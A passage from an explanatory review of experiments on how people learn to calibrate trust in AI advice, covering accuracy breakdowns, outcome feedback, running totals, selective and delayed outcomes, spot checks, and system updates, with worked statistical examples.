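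Yet they were better at telling when that AI was wrong. The gap between how often they accepted its right and wrong advice was 24 percentage points, compared with 13 for the AI that failed on hard questions. This makes sense, because people can catch a mistake more easily when they know the answer. Like Lu and Yin's low-agreement model, this AI could help its users more, and their accuracy improved slightly more with it. But they rejected nearly two thirds of its valid corrections. If they had seen a record showing that its mistakes were mostly on easy questions, they might have accepted more of its advice on the hard ones.

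Such comparisons are rare. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Telling people about weak spots

Developers can spare users this slow learning by telling them where an AI fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 online workers, who judged whether reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 worked with an AI described as 90% accurate, and 25 worked with the same AI and got extra information about its weak spots. Ten of the 30 cases came from two groups on which the AI did much worse than usual, and the extra information was the AI's accuracy on that kind of case.

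These descriptions could make people more accurate because people corrected some of the AI's mistakes in the groups of cases where it performed poorly, and relied on it more in the other cases, where no warning appeared. A developer who admits specific weaknesses may therefore lead people to rely on the AI more where it performs well. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people reported trusting the AI or how helpful they found it.

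The benefits were not universal. A warning adds little if the mistake is already obvious. When there are more than two options, it also can't help people who don't know the right answer, since knowing that a bird isn't a sparrow doesn't tell them what it is.

The design probably favoured the descriptions. A third of the 30 cases came from the AI's weak groups, so its accuracy across all 30 was probably below the stated 90%. People without the descriptions therefore lacked a breakdown and also had an overall figure that didn't fit their questions.

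### Accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared a breakdown with an overall figure and a confidence score. In the experiment, 272 Americans used census data to judge whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Four groups had help from an AI that was right on 80% of the cases, and a fifth worked alone. Everyone did 10 practice cases and 40 paid ones, and learned after each whether their answer was right. Because there were only two possible answers, those with AI help could also tell whether the AI had been right, so the experiment measures what other kinds of information add to outcome feedback.

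To build the breakdown, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the AI would be wrong. A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. For each case, participants in one condition saw the AI's overall accuracy and its "accuracy for similar individuals", meaning the share of people in the same group whose income the AI had predicted correctly.

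The tree was right only 66% of the time about whether the AI had made a mistake. It had also learned from mistakes the AI made on its own training data, where the AI was right 90% of the time, and an AI may make different mistakes on new cases.

The researchers deliberately included cases where the extra information misled people. For half of the AI's mistakes, the confidence score and the accuracy on similar cases were both below 80%, which was a useful warning, but for the other half both were above 80%. The table gives each group's average score and estimates of how often people followed the AI. The estimates come from the researchers' statistical model and are for a 37-year-old who got eight of the ten practice cases right.

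| What participants saw | Average score | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong and the figures were high | Followed it when it was wrong and the figures were low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% | 93% | 85% | 61% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 95% | 88% | 69% |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 97% | 94% | 49% |
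| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 97% | 91% | 47% |

When the breakdown correctly indicated that the AI was mistaken, people followed the AI less often than those who saw only its answer. When the breakdown wrongly indicated that the AI was right, they followed it more often. Both effects were statistically significant, as they were for the confidence score. The breakdown and the confidence score did not differ significantly in how well they helped people reject mistakes.

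Only the groups that saw confidence scores or accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than people who worked alone, and those two groups didn't differ significantly from each other. Seeing the AI's overall accuracy made no significant difference. The data therefore support a narrower claim than the abstract's statement that information about the AI's performance improves people's results. The researchers also recruited the people who worked alone in a separate batch, so random assignment didn't ensure that they were comparable with the other groups.

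Comparing the breakdown with the AI's answer alone would be fairer, because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random. The breakdown raised scores by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so the difference could be due to chance. Any benefit probably came mostly from right answers, because there were 32 of those and only eight wrong ones. A 4-point rise in how often people accept 32 right answers adds about 1.2 correct decisions. Changes in how many wrong answers people accepted come to about 0.3 decisions in total.

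Participants also couldn't learn the AI's error boundary from this breakdown. They saw a percentage for "similar individuals" but weren't told what made those individuals similar, because the researchers feared that the full tree would overwhelm participants. Such a percentage works much like a confidence score, which may be why the two had similar effects. A label such as "self-employed people over 60" would have let users recognise the same kind of case later, even without the percentage.

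### Practising on an AI's mistakes

Another approach is to have people examine an AI's mistakes before they rely on it. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI highlighted the words that most influenced its verdict. Participants judged ten reviews, then eight practice reviews, then ten more. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten.

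During practice, three of the four groups did a "debugging" exercise. They corrected the AI's highlights and said whether its verdict was right, then learned whether the verdict was right and which highlights they had missed. The fourth group did the same eight reviews as ordinary questions without feedback.

The exercise did not make people's estimates of the AI more accurate. They thought the AI had been right on about 6 of the last 10 reviews before the exercise and on 5.6 to 6.1 afterwards, when the true number was 8 both times. They also relied on the AI less. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% afterwards. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. People who saw the AI's worst examples first had the largest drop in correct switching, from 43% to 29%.

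The exercise may not have caused these declines. The change in reliance from the first ten reviews to the last ten didn't differ significantly between the four groups, including the one that got no feedback. People may instead have become tired, since the study took 51 minutes on average.

If the exercise did reduce reliance, the choice of practice reviews offers a good explanation. To show the AI's strengths and weaknesses equally, He and colleagues chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. An AI with 80% accuracy would get four or fewer of eight reviews right only about one time in 18, so someone who took the practice reviews as typical would have been justified in trusting the AI less.

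People could also learn little from the mistakes about where the AI would fail next. The researchers balanced right and wrong verdicts across reviews with helpful and unhelpful highlights, so people could learn that the AI made mistakes, but not that it made them on a particular kind of review. A more useful exercise would show the AI failing repeatedly on a recognisable kind of review and succeeding on others, and would state how common each kind was.

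### Setting the AI's record beside the user's own

In the debugging study, people's estimates of the AI's accuracy also varied with their own ability. Before anyone had seen outcomes, the quarter of participants who were most accurate on the first ten reviews thought the AI had got 6.9 of the ten right, while the least accurate quarter thought it had got 4.7. People who judge an AI by how often it agrees with them would produce this pattern. The participants who most needed the AI's help therefore rated it lowest, and a record of their own results might have corrected their estimates.

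Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, tested what happens when people can compare the two records. Australian psychology students saw moving dots and judged whether some of them were drifting left or right. On easy displays, the students were right about 95% of the time without help, and on hard ones about 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. An algorithm was right 70% of the time on both. With equal numbers of easy and hard displays, the possible strategies would give these scores:

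- Always deciding alone: (95 + 52) / 2 = 73.5%
- Always following the algorithm: 70%
- Deciding alone on easy displays and following the algorithm on hard ones: (95 + 70) / 2 = 82.5%

The algorithm's overall figure would mislead these students by making the algorithm look less accurate than they are. They need to see their own record for easy and hard displays separately to know when the algorithm can help.

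Even with little help, people had a roughly correct sense of when to rely on the algorithm. In the first experiments, which also used mammograms, the algorithm's advice appeared automatically on some cases. Students mostly overruled it when it was wrong on easy cases. On hard cases with advice, they got about 60% right, but could have got 70% by always following it.

In experiment 2, 162 students had to press a key and wait one second to see the advice. Some had practised only on easy displays and others on both easy and hard ones, with feedback after each answer. On hard displays, students who had practised on both kinds asked for advice 40% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. Both groups asked for it on only about 8% of easy displays. Practising on hard displays hadn't made students better at judging the dots, so they had probably learned how much they needed help.

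After every 80 displays, half the students also saw a summary of their own accuracy on easy and hard displays. The summaries had no overall effect on how often students asked for advice, but they reduced requests from 24% to 15% among those who had practised only on easy displays. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students used the summaries to follow their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm. Seeing their own record can therefore encourage users to keep trying when they would do better to follow the advice.

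In Experiment 3, all 65 students saw their own accuracy and the algorithm's side by side for both kinds of display. Half were also told that the best strategy was to follow the algorithm on every hard display, and were shown after each block how much they would have gained or lost by doing so. These students asked for advice on 56% of hard displays and the others on 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy on hard displays was 65% for these students and 63% for the others.

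Students knew both records, and some also knew the best strategy, but they still turned down help on almost half the displays where they needed it. The payment scheme may explain part of this. Students who did well enough on the easy displays needed to get more than 65% of the hard ones right in only two of the six blocks to earn a bonus. After that, each request for advice took a second and earned them nothing. Students may also have wanted to test the algorithm or get better at the task. Requests on hard displays increased over the session, so a longer experiment might have brought students closer to the best strategy.

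#### When outcomes tempt people to extremes

Showing people how cases turned out made their decisions worse in an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. Online workers estimated the risk that a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date (1,156 people), or that a borrower would fail to repay a loan (732 people). Each made 40 estimates in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers scored every estimate with the formula

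score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the estimate is a probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The table gives the average scores.

| What people saw | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The algorithm's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The algorithm's estimate, then the outcome after each answer | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The algorithm's estimate after making their own | 0.782 | 0.813 |
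| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

When people made estimates about defendants, outcome feedback removed almost all the benefit of having an algorithm. The first outcome seems to have misled people about the task. In the feedback group, 43% of people gave the same estimate as the algorithm for the first defendant, but only 26% did on average for the rest, and many moved to estimates of 0% or 100%.

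People appear to have tried to match individual outcomes when they should have estimated the risk. This error resembles the overshooting that Ahn and colleagues found. A summary such as "of the people rated 30%, 31% were rearrested" would show what these estimates mean much better than 40 separate verdicts.

Green and Chen also conclude that people could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. People who said they were more confident in their decisions did no better, and in two of the groups estimating loan risk they did worse. People did not rate the algorithm as more accurate when it had done better on their cases.

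This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only the feedback group saw any outcomes. The others had no direct way to know how well they or the algorithm had done. Everyone had the same algorithm for a given task, so its performance varied only because people saw different sets of 40 cases, and even a careful observer would have found those differences hard to detect. The feedback group's results are more worrying, because even after 40 outcomes its members' confidence wasn't reliably related to how well they had done.

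#### Running totals

A running total may help most when individual outcomes depend heavily on luck. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024), online workers decided how many loaves a bread shop should order each day before knowing how many customers would want. Even the best order can lose money on an unlucky day. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose an order and then decided whether to replace it with an AI's. One group saw what they had earned so far beside what the AI's advice would have earned.

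The analysis included 609 people, and only 52 of them earned more than the AI. At the end, people who had seen the two totals rated their trust in the AI at 4.84 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.09 for people who had seen only its advice. But those who had seen the totals used the AI's order only slightly more often, 48% of the time compared with 45%, and that difference could easily be chance.

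Most people could see that the AI was ahead and still made their own choice more than half the time. In a shop with steady demand, following the AI throughout would have earned them only about 3% more on average. When demand varied widely, it would have earned them 27% more. In this version, people who saw the totals followed the AI 55% of the time, compared with 50% for people who didn't see them.

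Most of the people who saw the totals joined the study in September 2022 and the others joined in May. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways, so the higher trust is encouraging but not conclusive. The small difference in use fits the other studies, in which people who knew an AI was better often kept deciding for themselves.

### What a more detailed record costs

Every breakdown divides the same evidence into smaller samples. If an AI is right with probability p, the standard error of its observed accuracy over n answers is

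√(p(1 − p) / n)

If an AI is right 80% of the time, 200 recorded answers give an estimate of its accuracy with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If those answers are spread evenly over ten kinds of question, each kind has 20 answers and a standard error of 8.9 points. Reducing the standard error for each kind to 2.8 points would require checking 200 answers per kind, or 2,000 in total.

With so few answers of each kind, a breakdown will often show strengths and weaknesses that don't exist. Suppose the AI's true accuracy is 80% on all ten kinds. Its record still has about a 60% chance of being 65% or worse on at least one kind, and about a 50% chance of being 95% or better on at least one. A user who avoids the AI on its apparent weak kind and trusts it completely on its apparent strong one would be reacting to chance variation.

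The problem gets worse if a developer publishes results only for the kinds of question on which the AI did badly. Cabrera and colleagues sensibly advise describing only failures that are common or serious, because people ignore warnings that appear too often. But in a small test, the worst results are partly due to chance, so the AI's true accuracy on those kinds of question will usually be higher than the published figure. A developer can avoid this by using one set of answers to find the weak spots and another to measure how weak they are.

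Comparing the AI's record with the user's adds uncertainty. Suppose the AI is right on 16 of 20 questions of one kind and the user on 12. If their errors are independent, the 20-percentage-point difference has a standard error of about 14 points, so the user can't yet be confident that the AI is better at this kind of question.

A compromise is to combine the AI's accuracy on each kind of question with its overall accuracy. The ideal learner's rule for updating a belief can do this if the starting belief is the overall accuracy and counts for as much as S answers. The less the AI's true accuracy varies between kinds, the larger S should be. If it typically varies by about 10 points around an average of 80%, S should be about 15. An AI that got 13 of 20 geography questions right would then have an estimated accuracy of (15 × 80% + 13) / (15 + 20), or 71%, instead of the 65% in the raw record.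 If accuracy typically varies by only 5 points, S should be about 63, and the estimate would be 76%.

Developers can divide their data into many more groups than individual users can. Behzad and colleagues had data on nearly 200,000 people, and their tree sorted cases into about 260 groups, so each group could contain hundreds of people. A user who has checked 200 answers should probably divide them into two or three kinds at most, and choose those kinds before looking at the results.

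## Feedback that comes late, covers only some answers or describes an older version

A record of 200 checked answers is a good guide to the next answers only if they are similar to the ones in the record. An accuracy figure is a poor guide when the test questions differ from the user's, but outcomes from the user's own questions can be a poor guide too. They may arrive late and depend on many things besides the system's advice. They may also cover only the answers the user followed or checked, or describe a version of the system that the developer has since replaced.

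### Outcomes that arrive late and have other causes

In most of the experiments so far, people saw the outcome seconds after they answered. Feedback on advice about careers, money or health can take much longer. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two jobs to take may need a year to find out how the choice went, and will never find out how the other job would have gone. The result also depends on the manager, the economy and luck. Jones and colleagues found that participants learned which advisers to trust only when they saw outcomes, and warn that people often won't get such feedback in time. But their experiments compared immediate outcomes with no outcomes, so they don't show how much harm a delay does.

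The other causes alone can make outcomes nearly useless for judging an AI. Suppose the better of two options turns out well 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. An AI that picks the better option 90% of the time then leads to a good outcome in

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of cases

An AI that picks the better option 90% of the time leads to a good outcome in 58% of cases, and one that picks it 60% of the time does so in 52%. A 30-point gap in accuracy therefore produces only a 6-point gap in outcomes. A user who got a clear verdict on every answer could tell the two systems apart in about 13 answers. By the same formula, a user who sees only how things turned out needs about 425 decisions, which is far more than anyone makes about which job to take.

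A single bad outcome should therefore change the user's mind very little. Suppose a user thinks they are equally likely to have the better AI or the worse one. Learning that an answer was wrong lowers the chance that they have the better AI from 50% to 20%. Learning only that things turned out badly lowers it to 47%. People who treat a bad outcome as proof of bad advice will overreact. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) argues that people can't ignore outcomes when they evaluate decisions, partly because outcomes are easier to see than the quality of a decision process.

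Late feedback causes problems even when it clearly shows whether an answer was right. If feedback takes six months and a user follows one piece of advice a week, they will have acted on about 26 answers before they hear about the first. By then, they may also have forgotten what the AI recommended.

#### An experiment with delayed outcomes

When an outcome follows a series of decisions, people also have to work out which decision caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with 26 video-game players, who each commanded a fleet in six test games. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players divided their aircraft between attack and defence. One AI advised them on attack and another on defence. Players could see the score change during the game, but they were not told which earlier decisions had changed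 it.

Defence timing affected the score most. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence AI recommended sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, many players kept the same defence. Those who had attacked early often switched to attacking later, which affected the score less. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy and therefore the wrong adviser.

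The experiment had no group that learned the effect of each decision immediately, so it can't separate the effect of delay from the difficulty of the game. Attacking later may also have been a reasonable precaution because it kept aircraft in reserve.

The design also shows that an outcome can easily mislead people about an AI. Parakh and Feigh used well-trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games. Players scored higher in the easy games, so anyone who judged the advisers by the final score would have preferred the poorly trained ones.

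#### What could help

No single user makes 425 career decisions, but a developer or research group could follow thousands of users and pool their results. They would still need a fair comparison, ideally with advice assigned at random, because people who take an AI's advice may differ from people who don't.

For individual users, the usual proposal is a dated record of each question, the AI's answer, its confidence and the system version. When the outcome is known, the user can match it to the answer the AI gave instead of relying on memory. The record can't show whether the advice caused the outcome. Users can get some evidence sooner by checking the factual claims behind the advice, such as a tax rate or a notice period in a contract, although an AI can get those right and still give poor advice.

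Parakh and Feigh call for tools that help people trace causes over time, but their experiment didn't include one. A direct test of dated records would compare three groups who see outcomes immediately, late, or late next to a record of the original advice.

### Outcomes for only some of the answers

Users seldom check everything. Imagine a chatbot that answers 100 questions and gets 20 of them wrong. The user checks the 20 answers that look doubtful and finds that 10 are wrong. They could arrive at very different figures for its accuracy:

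| Answers the user counts | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 20 checked | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| All 100, treating every unchecked answer as right | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| All 100, as they really are | 80 of 100 | 80% |

The user's suspicions were useful, since half of the doubtful answers were wrong, compared with one in eight of the others. But because the user checked the answers that looked wrong, the checked answers make the chatbot seem much less accurate than it is. The figure of 90% is too high for the chatbot alone. If the user corrects the 10 errors they found, 90 of the 100 final answers will be right, so 90% is the accuracy of the user and the chatbot together.

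#### How people fill in what they did not see

Which of these figures a person arrives at depends on what they assume about the unchecked answers. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that people partly reconstructed their experience of a task from what they knew about the task in general, rather than simply recording the outcomes they had seen. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* reports three further experiments that support a specific version of this idea, in which people remember a case without feedback as if it had the outcome they thought most likely.

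If AI users do the same, someone who left an answer unchecked because it looked right will later remember it as right, which leads to the 90% figure. Someone who rejected an answer without checking it will remember it as wrong and come to think the AI is worse than it is.

These errors don't always lead to bad decisions. Elwin and colleagues found that people who learned from selective feedback performed no worse for it, although researchers had often worried that they would. The chatbot example suggests one way this can happen, since checking the doubtful answers and accepting the rest is sensible whether the chatbot is right 80% or 90% of the time. The mistaken belief can lead to a bad decision when the decision depends on the overall rate, for example if the user will let the chatbot work unsupervised only if it is right at least 85% of the time.

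When feedback covers only some answers, people also judge sources by how often those sources agree with each other. In an experiment in *The Delusional Hedge Algorithm as a Model of Human Learning* (2024), participants learned from several sources of opinion but saw outcomes on only some trials. Based on those outcomes alone, two of the sources deserved equal trust, but participants trusted one of them more if it often agreed with a third, reliable source on the trials without outcomes. Asking a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer is the same strategy, and it works only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

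#### When people see only the results of advice they followed

A company that hires the applicants an AI recommends will learn how those people perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. If 80% of all applicants would do well, an AI that picks names at random will have a success rate of 80%. Good training for the new staff might raise that to 90%, so the company could have a high success rate without any evidence that the AI helped.

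In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this problem for people's confidence in their own judgement. The reasoning applies equally to confidence in an adviser's judgement. They showed that someone with poor judgement can still get mostly good outcomes through a combination of a high base rate of good cases, selecting only a few cases, and the effects of the action itself. People could learn to be overconfident, and remain so, under a wide range of conditions.

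Seeing only some outcomes can also leave people with too little trust, if they stop using something after a bad experience. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) illustrates it with restaurants. A diner who overrates a restaurant goes back and discovers the mistake, but one who underrates it stays away and never does.

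The same can happen with an AI that is right 80% of the time on tax questions. If many people each ask it five tax questions, about 26% of them will see three or fewer right answers. Suppose these people stop asking it about tax and everyone else continues. The estimates of those who continue will settle near 80%, while those who stopped will still believe, on average, that it is right about 55% of the time. The average belief across all users is then about 73%, even though everyone counted correctly. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who use the worse-looking option less often but don't abandon it.

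None of this research on selective feedback used AI advice, and most experiments with AI have shown participants either every outcome or none. The arithmetic applies to any source of advice, but people may make different assumptions about the outcomes they don't see when the advice comes from AI. For instance, a chatbot's fluent explanation could make people more likely to remember an unchecked answer as right.

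#### Random spot checks

The obvious remedy is to check some answers that the user has no reason to doubt, and to let chance pick them. In the chatbot example, the user could check the 20 doubtful answers and then a random 20 of the other 80. On average, 12.5% of the random sample will be wrong, which gives

estimated errors = 10 + 80 × 12.5% = 20

The estimate of the chatbot's accuracy is now 80%, with a standard error of about 5 points. Because the random sample must contain a whole number of errors, the actual estimate would be 82% if it contained two and 78% if it contained three. Checking 40 answers at random would be about as precise, but it would catch only eight errors on average, compared with 12 or 13. Users can therefore follow their suspicions and still get a fair estimate, as long as they keep the random checks separate from the checks of doubtful answers.

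Two experiments with a recruitment task in *Living and Learning* (2012) come closest to testing this remedy. Participants started with wrong beliefs about which applicants were suitable, and saw how applicants turned out only if they hired them. Participants whose goal was high performance hired fewer people. Their beliefs shaped whom they hired, and the results seemed to confirm those beliefs, so the beliefs persisted. Those whose goal was to learn hired more people, saw a more representative sample and corrected their beliefs. Participants also assumed that the people they rejected were unsuitable, so those who hired fewer came to think that suitable applicants were rarer.

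The extra hires were much like spot checks, except that participants chose them, whereas a proper spot check selects cases at random. The experiments also gave participants a goal that people may not adopt on their own when checking has a downside for them. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who gives better service to the customers he expects to tip well. They do tip well, perhaps only because of the service. To find out, he would have to serve some of them badly and some of the other customers well, and risk losing money. Spot checks of a chatbot's factual answers take only time, but a company that wants to check an AI's rejections has to hire some people the AI advised against.

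### Records of a system that has changed

Developers regularly update AI systems, which can change their accuracy. Accuracy can also drift when the system stays the same but the world changes, as when a new tax law makes old answers wrong. In either case, a record that was fair when the user collected it no longer shows how accurate the system is.

An update that makes an AI more accurate can still make its users worse off. In Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, players won 4 cents for accepting a right answer from the AI and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. A player who knew that the AI failed only on small circles could look those up, accept the rest and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose an update then raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90%. The AI now gets small circles right but fails on large squares, a tenth of the objects.

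| What the player does after the update | Average earnings per object |
|---|---|
| Keeps looking up small circles and accepts the rest | 0.7 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 1.2 cents |
| Accepts everything | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2.0 cents |
| Looks up large squares and accepts the rest | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 cents |

The player who learned the old pattern best now does worse than someone who never learned it, and would see only that their earnings had dropped. Even a correct announcement that accuracy had risen from 80% to 90% wouldn't help them, because they need to know where the errors have moved.

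#### Whether trust follows reliability

Researchers at Dalhousie University have studied gradual changes in an automated aid's accuracy in a series of experiments. Online workers used the aid to judge whether blue or orange was more common in images made of squares or pixels of the two colours in a ratio of 51 to 49. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten trials, participants rated how much they agreed that they could trust the system.

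In the earliest of these experiments, by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked people to answer before seeing the advice, so they could tell when someone changed their answer. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) also showed people the correct answer after every trial.

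| Experiment | Outcomes shown | Answered before seeing the advice | Trust over the 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | No | Fell in both groups |
| Holland and colleagues | No | Yes | Flat, and the same in both groups |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | No | Flat, but higher in the group that began with a reliable aid |

People who saw every outcome did not adjust their trust as the aid changed, although Holland and Neyedli had expected them to. The group that began with a perfect aid reported more trust throughout, and there was no sign that the gap had closed by the last 50 trials, when that group's aid was right only half the time and the other group's was always right. People seem to have formed an impression early and kept it through 250 more verdicts.

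This result calls for caution. The statistical test for the gap seems to have counted repeated ratings by the same person as independent evidence, which would exaggerate its certainty. Some participants may not have been paying attention, which would flatten the average. In the 2024 experiment, Holland and colleagues excluded 59 of 139 people because their first answers were little better than guesses, and the 2025 paper describes no such screen. Agreeing that one "can trust" a system is also vaguer than estimating how often it is right. Hutchinson and colleagues' students gave such an estimate after every outcome, and their estimates did follow the changes, although slowly.

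The experiments also don't isolate the effect of feedback. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback kept trust steady, because trust had fallen when Rittenberg and colleagues gave none. But trust was just as steady in the 2024 experiment, which also gave no feedback, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the different experiments.

#### Whether behaviour follows reliability

People's behaviour seemed to follow the aid's reliability more closely than their trust did. In the 2024 experiment, they switched to the aid's answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. Over the whole session, the fitted trends were a rise of about 10 points and a fall of about 15. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. Holland and colleagues conclude that people can change how much they depend on a system without changing how much they trust it.

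The change may not have involved any learning. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time alone. When an aid disagrees with them, they give up a wrong answer 50% of the time but a right one only 35% of the time, because they feel surer when they are right. With a perfect aid, they disagree only when they are wrong, so they switch in 50% of disagreements. With an aid that is right half the time, their first answer is right in most disagreements, so they switch in only about 40%. Their switching rate differs by about 10 points between the two aids even though their opinion of the aid hasn't changed.

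Holland and Neyedli didn't measure switching. They found that people's accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, and inferred that people kept relying on it. Anyone who follows an aid at a constant rate will show this pattern, so it is evidence that people used the advice but not that they noticed the change in the aid's accuracy.

#### A temporary decline

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested what happens when an AI gets worse for a while and then recovers. They had 131 people classify either geometric shapes as type A or B, or pictures as real or AI-generated. Participants first did this alone and then, at least a day later, with advice from what they believed was an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% for 24 images each, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

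Peters and Scharlau report performance as d′, which measures how well people separate two categories. For someone who favours neither category, the average scores correspond to about 68% correct answers without advice, 84% with the good advice, 75% during the decline and 84% after the recovery. Participants therefore did as well with the advice after the bad phase as before it. The bad phase didn't make them noticeably warier or better at catching errors, although Peters and Scharlau had expected it to improve their performance. Over the whole session, participants accepted 86% of the correct advice and 45% of the wrong advice.

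The trust ratings from this study are hard to use because the paper describes them inconsistently. According to the results and discussion, trust fell once the advice had become clearly worse and did not recover when the advice improved again. According to the abstract, trust rose, and the published estimates also point to a rise if one applies the weights given in the paper. The change was small either way.

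A general warning did not protect against the decline. Peters and Scharlau told some participants beforehand to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. These participants gained slightly less from correct advice than the others, and there was at most slight evidence that wrong advice harmed them less.

Research on other kinds of repeated choice also suggests that people are bad at noticing change. Konstantinidis (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, describes two possible reasons: people may rely too much on their first experiences or too much on their latest ones. Holland and Neyedli's participants seem to fit the first explanation, and some of Hutchinson and colleagues' students, who reacted strongly to the latest outcome, seem to fit the second.

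#### Dated records and notices of change

A running total hides a change, because the old answers outnumber the new ones. Suppose an AI got 90 of 100 questions right before an update and 12 of 20 since. The total is 102 of 120, or 85%, which looks like a slight dip. If the record shows dates or version numbers, the user can see that the new version has been right only 60% of the time. An AI that was still 90% accurate would get 12 or fewer right in about one of every 2,400 sets of 20 questions.

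Twenty answers are still a small sample, and the old record may not be worthless, since a new version usually has something in common with the last one. The ideal learner's rule can combine them if the old record serves as the starting belief. If it counts for as much as 10 answers, the estimate for the new version is

(10 × 90% + 12) / (10 + 20) = 70%

If the older version's record counts for its full 100 answers, the estimate is 85%, the same as the running total. A notice of change gives the user a reason to reduce that weight when the system changes, rather than after seeing enough mistakes.

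*Requirements Engineering Framework for Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Software Systems* (2023) recommends that designers tell users when changes happen. This isn't evidence that notices work, and the experiments above can't supply it because the researchers changed the system's accuracy without telling anyone. They could repeat the same declines and recoveries, giving half the participants a notice at each change. Two kinds of notice are worth testing, one that mentions only that the system has changed and one that also lists the kinds of question on which it now does better or worse. The player in the assembly-line game could act on the second kind immediately, but after the first would know only that they had to start learning again.
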